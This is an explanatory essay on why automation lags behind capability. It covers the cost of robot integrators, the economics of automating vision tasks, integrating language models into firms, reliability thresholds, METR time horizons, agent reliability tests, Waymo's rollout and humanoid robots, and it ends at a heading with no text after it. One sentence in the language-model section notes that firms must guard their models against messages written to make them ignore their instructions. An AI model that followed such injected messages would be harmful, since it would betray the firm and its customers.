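Most manufacturers lack the skills to build a robot cell, so they hire a system integrator to design, install and program it. Robohub's *Integrators are dead long live the integrator* describes visits to integrators in Odense, Denmark, that also built and tested complete production lines.

Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) found that even after installation, manufacturers often need an integrator for small updates to a line. Robot makers use different programming interfaces and communication protocols, so knowledge of one system may not help much with another. A large integrator in the same MIT research, which The Robot Report summarised, said that "robots are now inexpensive, but integration is not."

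Small manufacturers may struggle to find an integrator at all. They typically need only one or two robots, where a large factory might need dozens, and ABI Research's *Universal Robots Struggles to Find System Integrators to Support Growth* explains that the costs of serving such small sites reduce an integrator's profits. Many integrators are also small. Stieler (2026), in *Report finds that while 500k+ robots were installed last year, partner layer*, describes a database of 4,296 integrators, machine builders and distributors in 64 countries. Of the roughly 3,400 with staffing data, 54% had fewer than 50 employees. Stieler also calls it a myth that collaborative robots, which are meant to be simpler to install, would make integrators unnecessary. Stieler's consultancy built the database and has an interest in the subject, but installing these robots does require risk assessments and knowledge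 of the particular process.

A shortage of people who can do this work could delay automation even where it would be profitable. In Breiter and Gasparotti's simulation, the company ran out of skilled technicians long before it had filled all the profitable places for robots, and it finished installing them about ten years later than it would have if cost were the only constraint. The delay depended heavily on how quickly the company could train technicians, so the ten-year figure is an illustration, not a forecast. All the integrators in Odense also had trouble hiring enough technical staff.

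American data show a strong link between integrators and Robot Hubs, the areas where robots are unusually common for the local mix of industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted an urban area as a hub if it was in the top quarter by this measure and had at least 20 plants in the data. Across 250 areas, those with at least one integrator were 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be hubs. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for union membership, education, the share of production workers and whether the area had been a major manufacturing centre 30 years earlier.

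This doesn't prove that integrators cause firms to adopt robots. Integrators may set up where their customers already are. Large plants could also explain both the integrators and the robots, because the hub measure adjusts for industry but not for plant size. An area with several big factories would tend to have more robots and more work for integrators, even if no factory bought a robot because an integrator was nearby.

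### Which vision tasks are worth automating?

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the work that computer vision could do would be worth automating at current costs. They searched almost 20,000 task descriptions in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and found 414 tasks in non-farm businesses that a vision system might do, such as checking products for defects. They surveyed people familiar with these tasks about how accurate a worker has to be. Then they estimated the cost of building an equally accurate system and running it for five years, and compared that with what firms of different sizes would pay workers for the task over those five years.

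The study's example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their work, so automating it would save about $14,000 a year. The study estimates that the engineering for a vision system would cost $1,765,000 up front and $242,840 a year for maintenance, so maintenance alone would cost about 17 times the savings. Over five years, at the study's 5% discount rate, the engineering would cost $2.87 million and automating the checks would save about $13,100 per baker. The bakery would need around 220 bakers to break even, not counting data or computing costs.

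Most firms are in the bakery's position. Vision tasks made up 1.6% of pay in American non-farm businesses, and only 23% of that was worth automating if each firm had to build its own system. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of vision-task pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% |
| The system produces twice as much value as the worker | 30% |
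| Data and computing are free, and a small team does the engineering | 49% |
| One system does each task for the whole US economy | 88% |

Even as AI systems get cheaper, many tasks may not be worth automating for years. In the study's simulations, which start in 2022, half of the vision tasks would be worth automating by 2026 if costs fell by half every year. If costs fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Each cut in cost makes automation worthwhile for smaller firms and smaller tasks, so costs have to fall exponentially for the share to rise linearly.

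The 23% figure is rough. The engineering costs come from a case study of a single project, which predicted time series and did not involve vision. About 40% of the tasks need accuracy above 95%, a range for which the researchers had no cost data and had to extrapolate. The estimates are also several years old. Cheaper engineering, including engineering done by AI, would move firms towards the 49% case. But on those assumptions the bakery would still need about 55 bakers.

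The study also considered only systems that match the worker's accuracy. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, modelled firms that could instead choose a cheaper, less accurate system and keep people for the remaining work. This can make sense because the last few points of accuracy cost the most. For a task that involves sorting images into two categories, a small training effort could replace 80% of the labour, and a much larger one 91%. With 500 categories, the figures were 35% and 75%.

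On this model, firms that build their own systems would automate tasks accounting for 10.8% of vision-task pay, with 2.4% fully automated and 8.4% partially automated. Adding the option of partial automation should not halve the share worth automating, so the drop from 23% must come mainly from other changes in the model. That sensitivity is a good reason not to rely too heavily on either number.

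Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this when firms build their own systems, but not when everyone shares them. If all the firms in an industry group shared one system for each task, automation would cover 96.7% of vision-task pay. Sharing across the whole economy would raise this to 99.6%, and almost all of it, 95.8%, would be full automation.

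Whether costs hold automation back therefore depends mostly on how much firms can share. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sharing would spread quickly, because vendors have to win customers one at a time and firms may not want to hand over their data. They describe a manufacturer of industrial parts that wanted to identify its products from customers' photographs of broken ones, but an outside vendor would be unlikely to have pictures of every part the company makes.

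### Connecting a language model to a company

Language models look much more like the shared case, because one provider pays to build a general model and customers in every industry use it. Svanberg and colleagues also noted that language skills carry over between settings better than vision does, and that firms often already have plenty of text from emails and customer support. Each firm still has to adapt the model to its own work. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the same team call this "last mile" customisation and argue that it will make automation slower than technical progress suggests.

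The price of an AI model doesn't include the work of fitting it into a workplace, just as the price of a robot doesn't include its safety fence. Suppose a retailer wants a model to answer customers' questions about their orders. The model needs access to the order records, which may be spread over several old databases with conflicting records. It has to check who is asking, so that it doesn't reveal one customer's address to another. The retailer must protect it against messages written to make it ignore its instructions, keep records of what it does, and decide when it should pass a customer to a person. Staff also need new procedures, or they may check every answer and save no time.

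Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, sorts the costs of fitting AI into a workplace into six groups: data, identity and access, security and compliance, governance, change management, and ongoing upkeep and use. Preparing the data often takes the most effort. Costa argues that these costs, not the quality of the models, are now the main obstacle to companies getting value out of AI.

This is plausible for large companies in regulated industries, and Costa accepts that model quality may matter more for very small firms with simple data. But Costa works for an IT services company and draws partly on personal experience of such projects. The paper's breakdown of effort is illustrative, and so are its survival rates for the six stages from choosing a model to producing measurable value. If 60% of projects passed each stage, fewer than 5% would pass all six. This example shows how moderate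 losses can compound, but not where real projects fail or what it would cost to save them.

### Why a firm may wait for next year's system

Even when a system would pay for itself today, a firm may do better by waiting. Most integration spending is sunk, so the firm can't get it back if something better comes along. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this as a choice between deploying now, running a small pilot and waiting. It uses real-options theory, which puts a value on being able to decide later.

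In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a firm is looking two years ahead. Integration costs $100,000, and today's system would save $60,000 a year. Next year's system is equally likely to save the same amount or $240,000 a year. If the firm installs today's system, it will get only a fifth of any improvement, because the rest would require new integration work.

- **Deploy now.** The firm spends $100,000 and saves $60,000 in the first year. In the second it saves $60,000 or $96,000, an average of $78,000. Its expected gain is $38,000.
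- **Wait.** If the new system is no better, the firm doesn't buy it and loses nothing. If the new system is better, the firm pays $100,000 and saves $240,000. Its expected gain is half of $140,000, or $70,000.
- **Pilot.** The firm spends $10,000 on a trial that teaches it to get 25% more out of whatever system it later installs. The better system would then save $300,000. After the cost of the trial, the expected gain is $90,000.

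Deploying now is profitable, but waiting is worth almost twice as much, and the pilot is worth even more. A firm could also deploy now and pay for integration again if the better system arrives, but its expected gain would be $60,000, less than it would gain from waiting.

Faster progress can therefore delay deployment. If the better system saved $300,000 instead of $240,000, the expected value of waiting would rise by $30,000, while that of deploying now would rise by only $6,000. A survey would record the waiting firm as a non-adopter and might count the firm running the pilot as an adopter, although neither has automated anything yet.

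The result reverses if the firm can upgrade cheaply. If the installed system captures nine-tenths of any improvement, perhaps because the firm can swap in a new model without changing anything else, deploying now is worth $101,000 and becomes the best choice. In Tewari's own example, deployment likewise moves from last place to first when the share of progress it captures rises from 20% to 80%. This should make waiting less attractive for language models than for robots, as long as the firm's data connections and procedures still work with the new model. A new robot may need different fixtures, guarding and programming.

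Waiting also stops making sense once today's system is good enough. If it already saved $100,000 a year, deploying now would be worth $114,000 even if the firm got only a fifth of future improvements, while waiting would still be worth $70,000. Competition is another reason to deploy now, because a firm that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, chose the model's numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from company data. The model shows that waiting can be rational, but it doesn't measure how many firms are waiting for this reason.

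## How reliable must a machine be before it can work unattended?

A machine can work unattended once its mistakes cost less than the labour it saves. A 70% success rate can be enough if errors cost little, but even 99% can be too low if they cost a lot. The best AI models now succeed about half the time on some tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, but they are dependable only on much shorter ones. Estimates of how long it takes to get from 50% to 99% success on the same tasks range from under two years to more than a decade.

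### The reliability threshold

The payback calculations for robots assumed that the machine does the job correctly. Once failures are included, automation pays when

machine cost + failure rate × cost per failure + checking cost < cost of the person

with every cost measured per task. The highest failure rate at which automation still breaks even is therefore

(cost of the person − machine cost − checking cost) / cost per failure

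and the reliability threshold is 100% minus that rate.

In an example with made-up numbers, a machine takes over two office tasks from a worker who costs the company $30 an hour, and nobody checks the machine's work. Sending a customer's email to the right department takes the worker one minute, and a mistake costs $1.50 because a colleague has to forward the message. Paying a supplier takes ten minutes, and a wrong payment costs $900 on average.

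| | Sorting an email | Paying a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the person | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Machine cost | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| Cost per failure | $1.50 | $900 |
| Highest failure rate that breaks even | 30% | 0.5% |
| Reliability threshold | 70% | 99.5% |

An email sorter that got a quarter of its messages wrong would still save money, while a payment system that got one payment in a hundred wrong would cost almost twice as much as the clerk. People make mistakes too, which slightly lowers the accuracy the machine needs. If the clerk gets one payment in 500 wrong, those errors add an average of $1.80 to the cost of each payment, and the machine needs to be right only 99.3% of the time.

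The company could instead have the clerk check everything the machine does. Suppose the machine gets 90% of payments right and each check takes eight minutes and costs $4. Redoing the wrong payments adds an average of 50 cents, and the machine itself costs 50 cents, so the total is $5, the same as the company paid before. If a check takes only two minutes, the total falls to $2 and the system is well worth having. These totals assume that the clerk catches every error. A clerk who misses one error in 20 lets through mistakes in 0.5% of all payments, which adds about $4.50 per payment and wipes out the saving.

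Failures do much less harm when a machine can detect them, as the Postal Service's address reader could. A machine that guessed at the addresses it couldn't read would have needed a far higher success rate.

### What 96% means over a shift

Small differences between success rates in the high nineties can greatly change how much human help a robot needs. A robot that attempts 60 picks an hour makes 480 attempts in an eight-hour shift. At 96% success, it fails about 19 times, or once every 25 minutes. If each failure takes someone five minutes to fix, the robot needs 96 minutes of human work per shift, and one person could look after at most five such robots.

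Cutting this to an average of one failure per shift requires a success rate of about 99.8%. That increase of less than four percentage points reduces the number of failures by a factor of 19. Even then, only about 37% of shifts would have no failures. Getting nine shifts in ten without a failure requires a success rate of about 99.98%. Avoiding even one failure matters most at night in an empty building, where the first dropped item may stop the robot until morning.

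### How errors build up over a long task

Many tasks consist of steps that all have to go right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, failures are independent and nobody corrects anything, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability

success = p^n

A machine that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. To complete the 100-step task 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

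Repairing errors can improve reliability as much as making far fewer of them. If a system succeeds at each step with probability *p* and detects and repairs a share *r* of its failed steps, its failure rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). A system with 95% success per step completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. If it repairs four out of five of its errors, its success rate per step rises to 99% and it completes the task 82% of the time.

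But a system can recover only from mistakes it notices in time, and some steps, such as sending money to the wrong account, are hard to undo. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows as a weakness of leading AI systems. Failures are also often not independent. For example, one wrong number early in a spreadsheet can spoil every step that uses it.

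### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the "50%-task-completion time horizon". They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human expert needs (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The time horizon is the human time, not the AI's running time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

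According to METR (2026), the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

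The exact lengths are uncertain. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributed the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks and a test that the model had nearly mastered. METR has since added longer tasks, but it still has to estimate how long they would take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon.

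A 50% horizon is useful for comparing models, but not for deciding whether one can work unattended. A payment system that was wrong half the time would lose the company $450 per payment on average, and even the email sorter would miss its threshold at that error rate.

### From 50% to 99%

A simple model converts a 50% horizon into horizons at other success rates. It assumes that the AI has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, measured in human time. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of the task, then

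success = 0.5^(t/h)

and the horizon at success rate *q* is h × ln(q)/ln(0.5). For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, this gives:

| Success rate | Task length the model implies |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

The 27 hours was measured, but the other lengths assume a constant failure rate, which seems too optimistic about high success rates. According to *tdko's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2025), METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. If the ratio for GPT-5 still held, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would mean about five hours at 80%, rather than 8.7.

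Tasks also don't get steadily harder for AI as the time they take a person increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty was nearly constant across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that is 99% reliable on two-minute tasks might therefore be almost as reliable on half-hour ones, and a small change in its success rate could move its 99% horizon from one end of that range to the other.

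Data from actual work fit the model even less well. OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete, without anyone stepping in, the research tasks its staff delegate. For October 2026, the estimates were 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks that would take four to eight, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares its success rate, so 46% should have fallen to about 21%.

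If success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, they also rise slowly as tasks get shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times too long at 80% success based on OpenAI's data, and 41 times too long based on Google's internal data. Naam's figures put OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because Naam had to convert a different index of AI ability into METR horizons, and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But the gap would be large even if the factor of 33 were several times too high.

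The kind of task probably matters more than its length. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). No single horizon can describe both results, and splitting a long job into short pieces may improve reliability less than the constant-rate model implies.

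### Doing the same task twenty times

A firm that automates a task wants the automation to work every time. Researchers test for this by giving an agent the same task repeatedly. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by the average success rate and reliability by the share of tasks the agent completes on every run. If runs were independent and all tasks equally hard, an agent with success rate *p* would pass *k* runs in a row with probability p^k. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the same formula but warns that real runs often deviate from it.

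The most detailed results come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a test of office work by researchers at Microsoft and several universities. They built 507 tasks, such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to an application. An agent had to question a simulated customer or colleague, follow the company's written policy and update its databases. Software then checked the final state of the databases, and the agent failed if it had changed anything it shouldn't have. The researchers ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task.

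Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average success rate of 66.5%, and it completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 runs. The Chinese model Kimi K3 averaged 57.4% but completed only 17.6% of the tasks on every run. The gap in reliability, about 30 points, is much larger than the nine-point gap in average success, so an employer who looks only at averages can miss large differences in reliability.

If the runs were independent and the tasks equally hard, Claude Opus 5 would have passed all 20 runs about 0.03% of the time. Its actual score was much higher, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. A firm that could identify the dependable tasks in advance could automate those and leave the rest to people. But 20 successes don't prove much when errors are expensive, because an agent that fails one time in 20 has a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs.

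Retrying helps less than an average success rate suggests. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded 51.7% of the time on average. If its runs had been independent and the tasks equally hard, 20 attempts would almost certainly have included a success, but it failed all 20 on more than a tenth of tasks. Retrying also requires a way to recognise which attempt succeeded. In many of the failed runs in this test, the agent made valid changes to the database and ended the conversation normally. Such failures take more work to detect because nothing on the surface shows that the result is wrong.

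Even when agents succeed, their steps and costs can also vary from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures both kinds of variation, because inconsistent steps make an agent's work harder to audit and unstable costs make it harder to budget for.

Performance on real jobs is weaker than the time horizons might suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that lead its own index of AI capabilities. METR has found a similar weakness in work that requires judgement. Its staff asked models to design new tests for AI and considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). On coding and optimisation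 tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people in the study.

### Does reliability always trail capability by years?

Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what AI can do and what it does reliably the "capability-reliability gap", and consider it a major barrier to useful agents. One of their examples, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* recounts, is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis. The tool seemed highly accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

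The history of address reading supports them. Between 1999 and 2014, the share of the Postal Service's handwritten mail that machines couldn't read halved about every 3.3 years. That is slow, but the rate isn't fixed, and AI is improving much faster on some tasks.

Under the constant-rate model, the 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, a gap of 6.1 doublings. On METR's trend of one doubling every 3.6 months, a model should reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about 22 months after another model reached 50%. Each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes 3.3 more doublings, or another year. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, going from 50% to 99% would have taken more than three and a half years.

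Evidence from workplace tasks suggests a longer wait. OpenAI's agents failed 77% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 54% in October, so their failure rate was halving about every 14 months. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it was halving about every 17 months. An MIT team led by Matthias Mertens found much slower progress, as Murray explains in *How will AI automation hit*. The team collected more than 60,000 judgements from workers on AI responses to over 6,000 text-based tasks, and the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The table is based on the assumption that each pace continues from 50% to 99% success.

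| Evidence | Failure rate halves about every | Time from 50% to 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's current trend, with a constant failure rate | 3.6 months | 22 months |
| OpenAI's delegated research tasks | 14–17 months | 6–8 years |
| Workers' judgements of text-based tasks | 2.2–2.8 years | 12–16 years |

None of these is a reliable forecast. METR's tasks have answers that software can check, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checking is easy. OpenAI's figures cover only seven months, and its staff changed what they delegated during that time. The MIT figures stop in the third quarter of 2025, before most of the agents discussed here existed, so they probably understate the current pace. But they also favor the AI in one way, because the researchers gave it all the information it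 needed. Using any of the three as a forecast assumes that the last failures will disappear as quickly as the first, which didn't happen with handwriting.

Together, they suggest that a gap of years is about right for tasks that need at least 99% reliability, though it could be two years in software and much longer in work that is hard to check. Where the threshold is 70%, as with the email sorter, the constant-rate model and METR's trend imply only about three and a half months, so the gap is not always years. A firm can also shorten the wait by lowering the threshold, for example by sending uncertain cases to a person or making mistakes easier to reverse.

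Even if a system is reliable enough, a company needs time to confirm it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of payments go wrong, the company would have to see about 600 correct payments in a row. An office that makes 100 payments a day could reach that number in six days. If the acceptable failure rate were one in 100,000, the office would need about 300,000 correct payments in a row, which would take more than eight years. A major change to the system could mean starting again.

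## How far have driverless cars and humanoid robots got from demonstration to regular work?

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, 13 years after driverless cars first drove through traffic in a contest. By October 2026 it was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas. Humanoid robots are much further behind. Makers have shipped thousands, but few do paid work. Waymo has needed far less time to start service in its later cities than in its first, so robots that share one learned model may also spread faster once they work well somewhere.

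### From a desert race to a taxi service

In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got as far as eight miles. When DARPA repeated the contest in October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours.

The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic, which the desert course had lacked. On a disused air force base in California, 11 vehicles had to obey road rules while driving among each other and cars with human drivers. Six finished. DARPA left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, so the contest convincingly demonstrated driving in traffic but not driving a taxi. A better date from which to measure the lag for taxis may be October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin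 in a Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. The first public driverless taxi service came 13 years after the contest and five years after Mahan's ride.

Google started its driverless car project in January 2009, and its cars could soon handle ordinary traffic on chosen routes. Getting them to handle rare events took much longer. A driverless taxi has to cope with a police officer waving cars through a red light or a mattress falling off a truck, and a test car may drive for months without encountering either.

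Proving that the cars were safe was slow for the same reason. Road crashes kill about 1.2 Americans per 100 million miles driven. A company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars do better. Google's and Waymo's cars had covered only about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, after 11 years. Waymo now adds 50 million driverless miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it could cover 250 million miles in 15 months.

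In the meantime Waymo relied on simulations, staged tests and data on less serious crashes. It also started in an easy place, the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide roads and little rain. It mapped the streets in detail before driving on them. In late 2017 it began testing there with nobody in the driver's seat. A year later it started charging passengers, but with a safety driver on board. It opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020.

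Permits took up more of the time in California, where a company needs approval from two state agencies. In August 2023 the second agency let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service at the end of 2024.

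### The robotaxi fleets today

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It serves 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*), about 4% of the nearly 400 in the United States, although the 15 include many of the largest.

Waymo's fleet is concentrated in the cities where it started. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for September, which put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, together about two-thirds of the total. Houston had just over 50, and San Antonio and Denver had a few dozen each, so most people who need a taxi in Denver will still get one with a driver.

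Waymo's cars are busy in the places where it has plenty of them. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 24 rides per car per day using Bloomberg's minimum fleet estimates, or somewhat fewer if the fleets were larger. But the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, which raises the cost of every ride.

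Vehicle supply is now a major constraint. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, writes that Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, and that it will also need more remote staff to help the cars. The fleet grew from about 1,500 in May 2025 to 4,000 in October 2026, doubling roughly once a year. To reach 20,000 on time, it would have to double every six months. Waymo has borrowed $5 billion, partly to expand the fleet, so money is less of an obstacle than it was, but the 2026 target looks very hard to meet.

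Waymo's Chinese rivals started later and grew quickly. Baidu began its driverless work in 2013 and got permission to charge for driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. By the end of October 2025 it reported 250,000 driverless rides a week. Baidu reached that level about three years after its first paid driverless service, while Waymo took four and a half years from its public opening in Phoenix. Baidu also designed a robotaxi that costs less than $30,000, far below the cost of the Jaguars that Waymo bought and refitted. Another Chinese company, Pony.ai, had over 1,100 robotaxis at the end of 2025.

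### Are the cars safer than people?

The most detailed comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers comes from Waymo's own researchers, in a 2025 journal paper. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, and compares them with human driving on similar roads in the areas Waymo served. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

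Waymo's employees chose the methods, and the human figures come mostly from police records, which miss many minor crashes. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo's cars drove most of these miles on city streets in good weather, and the total was too small to compare deaths. These problems could change the 85% figure considerably, but they are unlikely to reverse Waymo's advantage. El Español interprets newer company figures as showing that this advantage has not shrunk as the service has grown.

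### Later cities took much less time

Waymo usually announces that it is coming to a city about when its cars start driving there with people at the wheel. The time from then until the first public driverless rides roughly measures the lag for that city.

| Metropolitan area | Start of testing, or announcement | Public driverless rides | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | April 2016 | October 2020 | 54 months |
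| Los Angeles | October 2022 | November 2024 | 25 months |
| Miami | December 2024 | January 2026 | 13 months |
| Tampa | November 2025 | September 2026 | 9 months |

The table makes the later cities look somewhat faster by comparison than they were, because it uses a looser standard for them. The dates for Phoenix and Los Angeles are when anyone could ride, while Miami and Tampa opened gradually to people who had signed up. Los Angeles met that looser standard after 17 months instead of 25. San Francisco, which is not in the table, took much longer than any of these cities. Google's cars were on Bay Area roads from 2009, but Waymo couldn't charge the public for driverless rides there until 2023. Still, the drop from years to months is too large to be explained by the different standards.

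Waymo can also open several cities at once. It served the public in five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 and added ten in the next ten months, with Denver, San Diego and Tampa opening together (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It is also expanding quickly within its existing areas. In one week in October, it added nearly 250 square miles across five of them (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That is roughly a sixth of the area Bloomberg estimates it served in September.

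### Humanoid robots sold and humanoid robots at work

The research firm Omdia estimated that makers, mainly the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Factories installed more than 45 times as many conventional robots that year. Shipments are a poor guide to how much work humanoids do, because many buyers are universities and laboratories that experiment on them, or companies that have them dance or greet visitors. Other buyers use them to collect training data for future models.

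Agility Robotics has one of the longest records of paid work. Its Digit robots have carried plastic totes at a warehouse near Atlanta since 2024, and the logistics company GXO pays for them by subscription. In November 2025 Agility announced that the robots had moved more than 100,000 totes. This is a small deployment, averaging fewer than 300 totes per working day since the companies signed the contract in June 2024. One person could probably move that many in a few hours.

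The American company Figure put its robots to work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where their only task was to place sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding. By Figure's account, they loaded more than 90,000 parts in 11 months and ran for over 1,250 hours. That is about 31 forty-hour weeks, or less than a year's work for one person.

The Chinese battery maker CATL may have the most impressive factory deployment of humanoids. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that CATL uses them to plug connectors into battery packs and that the company claims 99% reliability at human speed. The connectors are on flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle because they twist and sag.

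Rivière and Denain also assessed five industrial tasks for robots of any shape. Only one, picking and placing varied items, had reached what they call production deployment, and humanoids were not doing it. Their examples are Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows goods at close to human speed, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a mobile arm that unloads boxes from containers. Roboticists they interviewed put the reliability of such warehouse systems above 99%. Even in laboratories, robots still had significant limits in connecting cables inside a computer and inserting small objects such as keys. Furniture assembly was at an early research stage. A humanoid body is rarely the best one for an industrial job, so slow progress by humanoids doesn't necessarily mean slow progress in automation.

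### What Google's 96% at Mercedes means

In March 2024, Mercedes-Benz agreed to test Apollo, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik. Weatherbed reported at the time that Apollo would first bring parts to workers on the production line. Google DeepMind's software later took over control of the robot. Until July 2026, DeepMind's models could control only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. Google DeepMind (2026) then announced a model that also made the robot walk, bend and reach.

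The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came in November. Parada (2026) presented it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of AI that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Google tested it on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo took metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

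Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line was moving, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. If a success meant one bracket rather than a full set, and errors were independent, a set of ten would be completely right only about two-thirds of the time, and someone would have to check every set. The result is better evidence that Apollo can do the task than that Mercedes could leave it unsupervised, so 32 months after Mercedes signed up, the robot was still a proof of concept.

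The underlying ability is improving fast, though unevenly. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists November laboratory tests in which the new model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time and took down a hanging mug 75% of the time, compared with 0% and 29% for the earlier model. Success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0% to 52%. But Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* includes a figure of 32%, which Google reported in July for its previous model on a dustpan task. The two sets of tests must have used different set-ups or different earlier models, so part of the apparent improvement could come from the choice of baseline.

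### Thirty unfamiliar homes

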